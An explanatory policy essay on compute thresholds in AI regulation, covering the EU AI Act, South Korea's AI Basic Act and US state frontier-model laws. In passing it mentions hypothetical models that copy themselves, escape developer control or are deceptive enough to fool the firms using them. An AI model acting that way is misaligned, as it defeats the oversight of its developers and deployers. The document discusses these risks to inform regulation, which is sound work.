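These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measurement of risk. They are weaker reasons to reject a compute threshold for deciding which developers must test their models, because a regulator would use those tests to find out which of Google's two models was safer. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But carmakers must pass crash tests before they sell a car, whoever will drive it, so the comparison fits binding duties on developers better than voluntary codes.

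In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, but they wanted no penalties at first. Like Google, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. France had drafted the 2022 article that gave high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems, though it did so as chair, on behalf of all the member states.

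### From 10^26 to 10^25

Spain's next text, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023), made concessions to the opponents. The text relied heavily on codes of practice, and Spain described it as containing "only very limited obligations". It also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and "very capable" models became models "with systemic risk".

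The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which the negotiators had before them on 6 December, reversed some of these concessions.

| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers stricter duties | Level expected of the best models in 2024–25, with no figure | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Number of users that triggers stricter duties | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users of a system | 10,000 business users of a model | None |
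| Who must evaluate models | All providers | All providers | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | By outside experts for very capable models and widely used systems | No separate duty | Required for models with systemic risk |

The compute threshold dropped by a factor of ten in eight days, so the strictest duties, including adversarial testing (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), would reach more models. Ordinary general-purpose models no longer needed a formal evaluation, but their providers still had to write technical documentation, inform downstream firms, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models were exempt from the first two of these duties unless they posed a systemic risk.

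The December text also described systemic risk more fully than the November definition, which referred to serious effects on products, capital, services and society. The December text listed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, failures of human control, discrimination and disinformation.

France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of practice in place of legal duties. The Act kept the codes, but mainly as a way for developers to show that they met binding duties. If the developer of a systemic-risk model did not follow an approved code, it would have to satisfy the Commission that it complied by other means. If no adequate code was ready in time, the Commission could write the rules itself.

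The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Kutterer traces much of its substance to the Parliament and its structure to the Council, with elements borrowed from the EU's laws on digital platforms. The agreement defined systemic risk as specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This left a gap, because a less capable model can also be dangerous if it is good at one harmful task or if users can remove its safeguards.

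### Whether a model chapter fits a risk-based law

The Commission had presented the AI Act as a risk-based law. The legal scholar Martin Ebers holds that a separate category for models contradicts this approach. The objection is that risk depends on context, as with Birch's three products, so duties imposed before anyone has chosen a use cannot be based on the risk of that use. Google had made much the same argument in its paper, calling the tiers "a radical departure" from the original proposal.

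The duties for ordinary general-purpose models are the best evidence for this view. Kutterer points out that they apply regardless of the risk a model poses. The required summary of training data helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work but does little to make a model safer.

Defenders of the model chapter can reply that users cannot address some risks themselves. Birch cannot check how Alder selected its training data, and the hospital knows even less. In October 2023 the Council of the EU gave this as a reason for requiring documentation from every developer, since downstream firms need it to build safe and lawful systems. But this argument supports only a duty to share information. A purely use-based law could include such a duty, owed only to customers that build high-risk systems.

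The reply is stronger for harms that involve no responsible user, such as a criminal's search for flaws in hospital software. If a model copied itself onto outside computers, there might be no deployer to hold responsible. In such cases the developer is often the only party that could have tested the model or limited access to it beforehand. Even Google conceded part of this point in its paper. It argued against user numbers as a trigger, saying that harmful capabilities already present in a model drive risk, and noted that some forms of release let users remove safety filters.

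Kutterer observes that the Act was modelled on product-safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer. On that view, extending duties to the developer of a product's most important component is a smaller change than Ebers suggests, though Kutterer leaves open whether the model chapter departs from the risk-based approach.

Ebers is right if "risk-based" means ranking uses by how dangerous they are, because a model is not a use. But if it means that duties should increase with the harm a product could do, rules for the most capable models can qualify, provided that they cover the right models. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* used a compute threshold to identify these models, but it also allowed a developer above the threshold to argue that its model posed no systemic risk, and the Commission to designate a model below it. Both procedures require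 someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and in 2023 Google and the Parliament agreed that the methods for doing so were immature.

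## The EU's compute threshold in operation

The final AI Act kept the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, but it set no figure for which models count as general-purpose. Article 3 defines such a model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which a developer cannot check with a calculation. The European Commission therefore added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, in its July 2025 guidelines. Above 10^23, Alder probably has to document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25, it also has to assess and reduce the risk that the model could cause large-scale harm.

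### Which models are general-purpose

To count as general-purpose, a model has to be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission decided against a list of abilities because general-purpose models vary too much. Compute is practical to use because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and 10^23 FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. Language is part of the criterion because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

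Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that the draft guidelines had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission had based that number partly on small models that universities and non-profits trained purely for research. It later decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold.

Some narrow models are trained with more than 10^23 FLOP but do not meet the criterion because they produce none of the listed outputs. The European Commission's examples are a chess program and a model of weather patterns, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Other narrow models meet the criterion and need an exception. A music generator that sings lyrics from a written prompt produces speech, but making songs is all it does well. A sound-effects generator may produce a few words of incoherent speech. The Commission would exclude both, along with models that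 only read text aloud, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of a picture.

The exception also works in the other direction, so an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose. This could matter for image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, which took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

### What a developer has to count

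For the 10^23 criterion, Alder counts only the operations that directly updated the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which includes nearly everything that made the model more capable. If Alder uses a model to write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Alder can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which the new one learned.

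Alder estimates the compute itself before the main training run starts, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. In the earlier example, Alder's model took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would be within that margin and would put the model below the threshold. Alder would still have to track its compute during training and after release, because the Commission treats any further training by Alder as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore cross the threshold after release.

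### Contesting the presumption of systemic risk

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Act then presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The developer can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk when it notifies the European Commission. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast scores on standard tests, and must meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards such as filters, because in the Commission's view a model with good filters still poses a systemic risk, which the filters help manage. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end, though they can return if the facts change.

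The Commission says that the level of ability in this test will rise as models improve. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023, but its developer could plausibly argue in 2026 that it no longer is. Developers of older or smaller models therefore have a way to avoid the systemic-risk classification, even if their models exceed the fixed compute threshold. A model can also lose that classification when competitors overtake it, even if it is just as useful to a criminal as before.

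*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring that a model both be highly capable and pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, with significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale. The Commission's guidelines allow a developer to argue that a highly capable model poses no such risk, but they mainly explain which arguments will fail.

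### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Only one of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns compute. The others include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and the number of users. The negotiators dropped the figure of 10,000 business users as a trigger, but it remains in the annex as a sign that a model has a large impact on the market.

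The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) at the end of July.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power covers ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. There is no reliable evidence that the Commission has designated ESM3 or any other model. A claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 appears only on a website of doubtful reliability.

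### Duties at each step

The European Commission lists the following duties. A model counts as open-source here only if anyone may use, modify and redistribute it without paying.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
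| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that don't follow it can expect more questions from the Commission.

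The Code requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Providers must also look for other risks that their models may pose, for instance to fundamental rights. These duties don't depend on the uses listed in Annex III, so Alder now has to consider whether its model could help someone write malicious software.

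Under the Code, developers are also expected to define risk levels in advance, including one they would consider unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning these requirements into a working risk-management system.

The legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects to the all-or-nothing classification of models. The Act sorts AI systems into several tiers, but a model is either classified as posing systemic risk or not, and Carey argues that this abandons the proportionality that a risk-based law depends on. The developer of a model just above the threshold has the same list of duties as the developer of one trained with a hundred times the compute. The objection is fair about the list, but the duties may require much less work from a developer whose model can do little harm, because there are fewer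 risks to reduce.

### The 2024 debate over compute as a filter

Before the Commission had enforced any of these rules, researchers disagreed about whether training compute should have this role. Heim and Koessler argued that it should, but only as a first filter. In their view, a compute threshold should show regulators which models to examine and make developers invest in understanding the risks. Tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs.

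The case for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute predict their data better, which tends to make them more capable. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and their failures matter more because people rely on them more. Heim and Koessler added that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler accepted that tests of a model's abilities indicate risk better, but a regulator cannot run those tests before the model exists.

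The computer scientist Sara Hooker took the opposite view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's claim that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which would make fixed thresholds shortsighted. One reason Hooker gave was that a model can gain ability after training, for example by working through a problem in steps or producing many answers and choosing the best.

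Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had given too little attention to the limited job a threshold can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar position. It calls thresholds imprecise but defends them as a simple way to pre-select models for closer scrutiny.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after the threshold is applied. If crossing it only leads to a few tests, catching some harmless models imposes little burden. The burden is heavier in the EU, where the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has every duty in the table's last column until the Commission accepts its arguments. Missing a dangerous model is also more serious if nobody uses the power to designate it.

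### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, shortly after these papers. Such a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers and tends to do better on hard problems when it works for longer. The computation a model uses to produce answers, called inference, does not count as training compute.

A model with 200 billion parameters, like Alder's, needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much, but the model's training compute stays the same. Alder's customers would have to ask about 500 million such questions to use 10^25 FLOP.

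A developer could train a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference at inference, which weakens the argument that thresholds are hard to evade. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. It also finds that none of the existing thresholds it compares attaches a duty to inference.

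The hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) regards inference as a threat to the whole approach, but notes that the gains level off until researchers find ways to use the extra computation. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much computation might waste most of it. Counting inference toward the threshold would also be difficult, because the total would depend on how people use the model. Alder could not know that total before release, and its model might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

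Epoch AI judges that o1 and its successor o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, since OpenAI most likely built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o. It thinks the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less. On these estimates, the threshold covered OpenAI's main reasoning models, as Heim and Koessler would have hoped, but missed cheaper ones that used the same technique, the kind of gap Hooker had warned about.

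### Reinforcement learning after the initial run

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, after an initial run in which the model learns to predict text. The model attempts many problems, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the initial training run. They pointed out that scaling laws described that run alone, and that later training was impractical to measure because many firms retrain the same model repeatedly. Later training also used little compute, usually about 1% of the initial run's and, apart from one small robotics model, no more than about 14%. They accepted, however, that improvements after the initial run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

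The argument about size is weaker now, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The EU's rule accounts for this change better, since it counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. Suppose Alder trains a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The model stays below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's method, but the EU's rule counts the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Alder has to notify the Commission. The one-third rule for firms that retrain someone else's model also avoids most of the measurement problem.

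Training compute may be a poorer guide to capability for reasoning models than for other models. Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores when the developer publishes no details, but it does not do this for reasoning models, because the usual relationship between compute and scores may not hold for them.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that ends around mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. It counts training runs, not products, so several versions of one model count once.

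The count of 33 models is uncertain because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When it tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. At least five of the 33 models had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so small errors could move them across the threshold.

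The total is certainly higher by now, because a fixed threshold covers more models each year. When the negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, Google had just announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took an estimated five times that much compute. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 46 times the threshold. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would take about 1,000 times the threshold by February 2027.

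Few models are trained with nearly as much compute as the largest one, and many more are trained with much less. As the largest training runs grow, the threshold falls relative to them, into the range where more models are found. The number of notable new models also grows by about 18% a year in the same scenario. More developers can therefore cross the threshold without catching up with the leaders.

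*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, around 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 forecast ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if investment booms. Epoch AI counts only publicly known, notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, so the real totals could be higher.

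### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including most of those on Epoch AI's list, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

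The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

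Critics doubt that the Commission has enough staff for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The threshold depends heavily on what developers report. Cloud providers could verify those reports, but only if a regulator arranges the checks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

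### Whether to raise the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, and accepts that it must do so when technological developments require it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

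In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the figure in force, and there is no sign that the Commission has changed it since.

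Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed most of the models on Epoch AI's list. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Both of the list's European models, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, would have dropped out. But if the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, they grow tenfold in about 18 months, and would then exceed the new threshold by the same factor as they had exceeded the old one before the change.

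A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models would be in that range in 2030, which a small regulator could handle. But Alder would struggle to know before training whether it would be covered, since that would depend on how much compute its competitors used. Models would also drop out of the rules as larger ones appeared, whether or not they had become safer.

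Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training makes models at a given level of compute more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Evidence that those models do little harm, or a growing number of small firms above the threshold, would be a reason to raise it. The Commission's decision to give less priority to the systemic-risk criteria is therefore unfortunate, because with a higher threshold the Commission would depend more on designation to catch dangerous models below it.

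### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also combines listed uses with a compute threshold. Firms have duties if their AI is put to a "high-impact" use, such as hiring, loan decisions, medical devices or energy supply. Separate safety duties apply to AI systems that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train and meet further criteria from the science ministry. These duties include assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life and monitoring for safety incidents. A presidential decree sets the compute figure, so the government can change it without a new law. The threshold is ten times the EU's and covers far fewer models, but a hiring tool built on a much smaller model can still fall under the high-impact rules.

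## US frontier-model laws: from a compute threshold to company size

Since 2023, American legislators have used the same figure as South Korea, 10^26 FLOP. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the binding statutes come from California, New York and Illinois.

### A threshold of compute, then of cost

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests, but they could still train and release any model. The order was aimed at models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, and it used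 compute as a stopgap for identifying them until the Commerce Department set better criteria.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the earliest model with a numerical Epoch AI estimate above 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later, so the threshold may never have applied to a publicly available model.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, began with the same compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the most common criticism was that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models. The legislature responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing.

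On the A100 chips of the earlier example, running at half their peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 178 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $356 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. If the price per operation fell to a quarter of that, the same training run would cost $89 million and fall below the bill's $100 million cost floor, though the model would be no safer. The floor protects small firms from a compute threshold that gets cheaper to reach every year.

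SB 1047 would have made developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is the under-inclusion argument against model-based rules. He also made the usual argument for use-based rules, objecting that the bill took no account of whether anyone used the AI in a high-risk setting.

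### Revenue replaces cost

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which did not address either objection. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, and sets no minimum training cost. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

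Under California's SB 53, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

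New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different trigger. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one. At the same assumed price, $5 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered a distilled model trained with about a seventieth of the 10^26 threshold.

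Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the cost floor, the clause on distilled models and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they brought the definitions close to California's. Without the cost floor, the law will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Removing the distillation clause was probably a mistake, because small models that learn from large ones can be very capable, and measuring their own training compute will not identify them. Legislators already knew about this gap, and the clause had addressed it.

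New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is similar to the other two laws, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

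| Text | Trigger | Who has the duties | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | The model's developer | Serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | The model's developer | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | All frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
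| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million, or distillation costing over $5 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue above $500 million | Mainly large frontier developers | Close to SB 53 |
| SB 315 (2026) | Similar to SB 53 | Frontier developers, with audits for large ones | Similar to SB 53 |

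These laws have much in common with the EU's code of practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, among American states and abroad, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The American thresholds are more rigid, though. Sexton points out that California and New York lack the EU's explicit power to designate a model below the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the legislatures would have to amend their laws to cover it.

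### What the harm definitions leave out

The harm definitions limit which risks a covered developer must look for. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

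The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up one victim at a time. If swindlers used a model to take $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, the $1.2 billion loss would come from 60,000 separate frauds. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves would be outside the definition for the same reason, however many users died over a year. The same reason would exclude a recruitment tool that rejected thousands of nurses because of their ethnicity, which also causes no deaths or property damage.

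Human oversight also affects which harms California's categories cover. Suppose a gang directs a frontier model, step by step, to break into hospital computers, and patients die. The attack does not clearly fit any of the categories, because the gang supplied meaningful human oversight and the model did not help with any of the four listed kinds of weapon. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The federal FRONTIER bill of July 2026 partly fills the gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

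That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), otherwise follows California's definition closely and has similar exclusions. A developer would not have to consider information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, or the lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price would not count as damage to property. But the bill's list of reportable incidents is wider than its list of harms. Developers would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt.

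Supporters of these laws can fairly answer that other laws already prohibit fraud and discrimination, and that a regulator focused on catastrophes needs a short list. Sexton agrees that rules for frontier models cannot deal with most misuse of AI. He adds that agentic products such as OpenAI's Codex are systems, not frontier models, so model-level rules do not cover the products themselves.

### The argument for company-based rules

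Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper in July 2025, between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. They share the general doubts about compute as a measure of risk, but much of their argument is about how a model-based law would work in practice.

A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which operations count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the developer repeats some of the work, and the law must say whether to count it twice. If a model keeps learning after release, the developer might have to add the compute from every later use to the model's total. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. The second model's abilities would come partly from the first, but nobody could say how much.

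Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could settle such questions, but they worry that each state would settle them differently, so that one model would be a frontier model in California and not in New York. Regulators would also have to audit training records to catch developers that chose a convenient method of counting, which would make nobody safer. The European Commission has since answered several of these questions in its guidelines, so a single regulator can manage the problem. It is harder to manage in the United States, where three states already have laws and each can interpret its own.

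A law based on a model's dangerous abilities, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, rather than on compute would be hard to apply because researchers disagree about how to recognise such abilities. The abilities also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a law would give developers good reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to regulation, and the public currently depends on developers to look.

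Use-based rules do not solve this problem either. If training has made a model deceptive, the firm that uses it is unlikely to notice and may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think use-based bills, such as Texas's HB 1709, impose paperwork on far more companies than a law on frontier developers would.

Their main positive argument is that some risks belong to a firm and cannot be found by examining any one of its models. Suppose Alder discovers a much more efficient way to train models and guards the secret badly. A foreign government could steal the method and build a powerful model, even though no model left Alder's computers. A rule about how Alder tests its models would not cover this poor security. Nor would it cover Alder failing to vet a new employee who sabotages its safety monitoring, or quietly abolishing the committee that reviews its riskiest decisions.

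Models can also be more dangerous in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a developer withholds all unpublished data on biological threats from a highly capable autonomous agent, but also has a much weaker model that has learned some of that data. Each model might pass its own safety test, and the danger comes from using them together. Hundreds of small models, each trained with little compute, may also be able to do in parallel what one large model does.

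Under company-based rules, regulators would also not have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a rule requiring a report on every new model would either demand reports too often or be easy to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase its models' abilities or the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

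Their sample trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending also covers a developer that only plans to spend that much in the current year. They prefer this trigger because companies change more slowly than models, and legislators without technical training can keep track of those changes. A high figure also exempts start-ups. By their count, only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so a small regulator could watch all of them. They leave open what these firms would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

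Spending is still a proxy for risk, and the argument holds only while the biggest spenders pose the most serious dangers. This is plausible for insider sabotage or the theft of research secrets, since the firms with the most advanced research have the most worth stealing. It is less plausible for help with weapons, because a cheaper model can acquire the same ability a year or two later.

### Size as a filter and size as a trigger

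The state laws use company size as a criterion but do not adopt most of this argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute replaces compute with spending. SB 53 applies a revenue condition only to developers already above the compute threshold, so the condition can reduce the number of companies with strict duties but cannot extend those duties to a developer below the threshold.

Suppose Alder earns $2 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI research, and its largest model is still the one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 does not apply to Alder, because it has never trained a frontier model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would. Cedar, a hypothetical investor-funded start-up, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It spends $600 million a year on AI research and earns $10 million. Cedar is a frontier developer under SB 53, though not a large one, so it must publish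 transparency reports but does not need a safety framework. It would have no duties under the sample statute.

The duties in SB 53 also mostly concern frontier models, even for large companies. Some apply to the company itself, such as explaining how it governs its safety work internally and protecting employees who report dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a law with a model trigger and company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 partly fits that description.

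### Objections to regulating by company size

Cedar is the obvious problem for a company-based law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. If only a few smaller firms have models with, say, serious biological risks, they suggest a second set of company rules. If such models spread further, governments might restrict who can own or use them, but they warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure resistant to attack. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risk.

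They respond that the largest developers would still need special rules in such a world, because their models would be the first to show new dangers. That is a good reason to have company-based rules, but not to rely on them alone. The lower tier in SB 53 is a partial remedy. It requires a firm like Cedar to publish information and report incidents, but it doesn't cover a small firm whose dangerous model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

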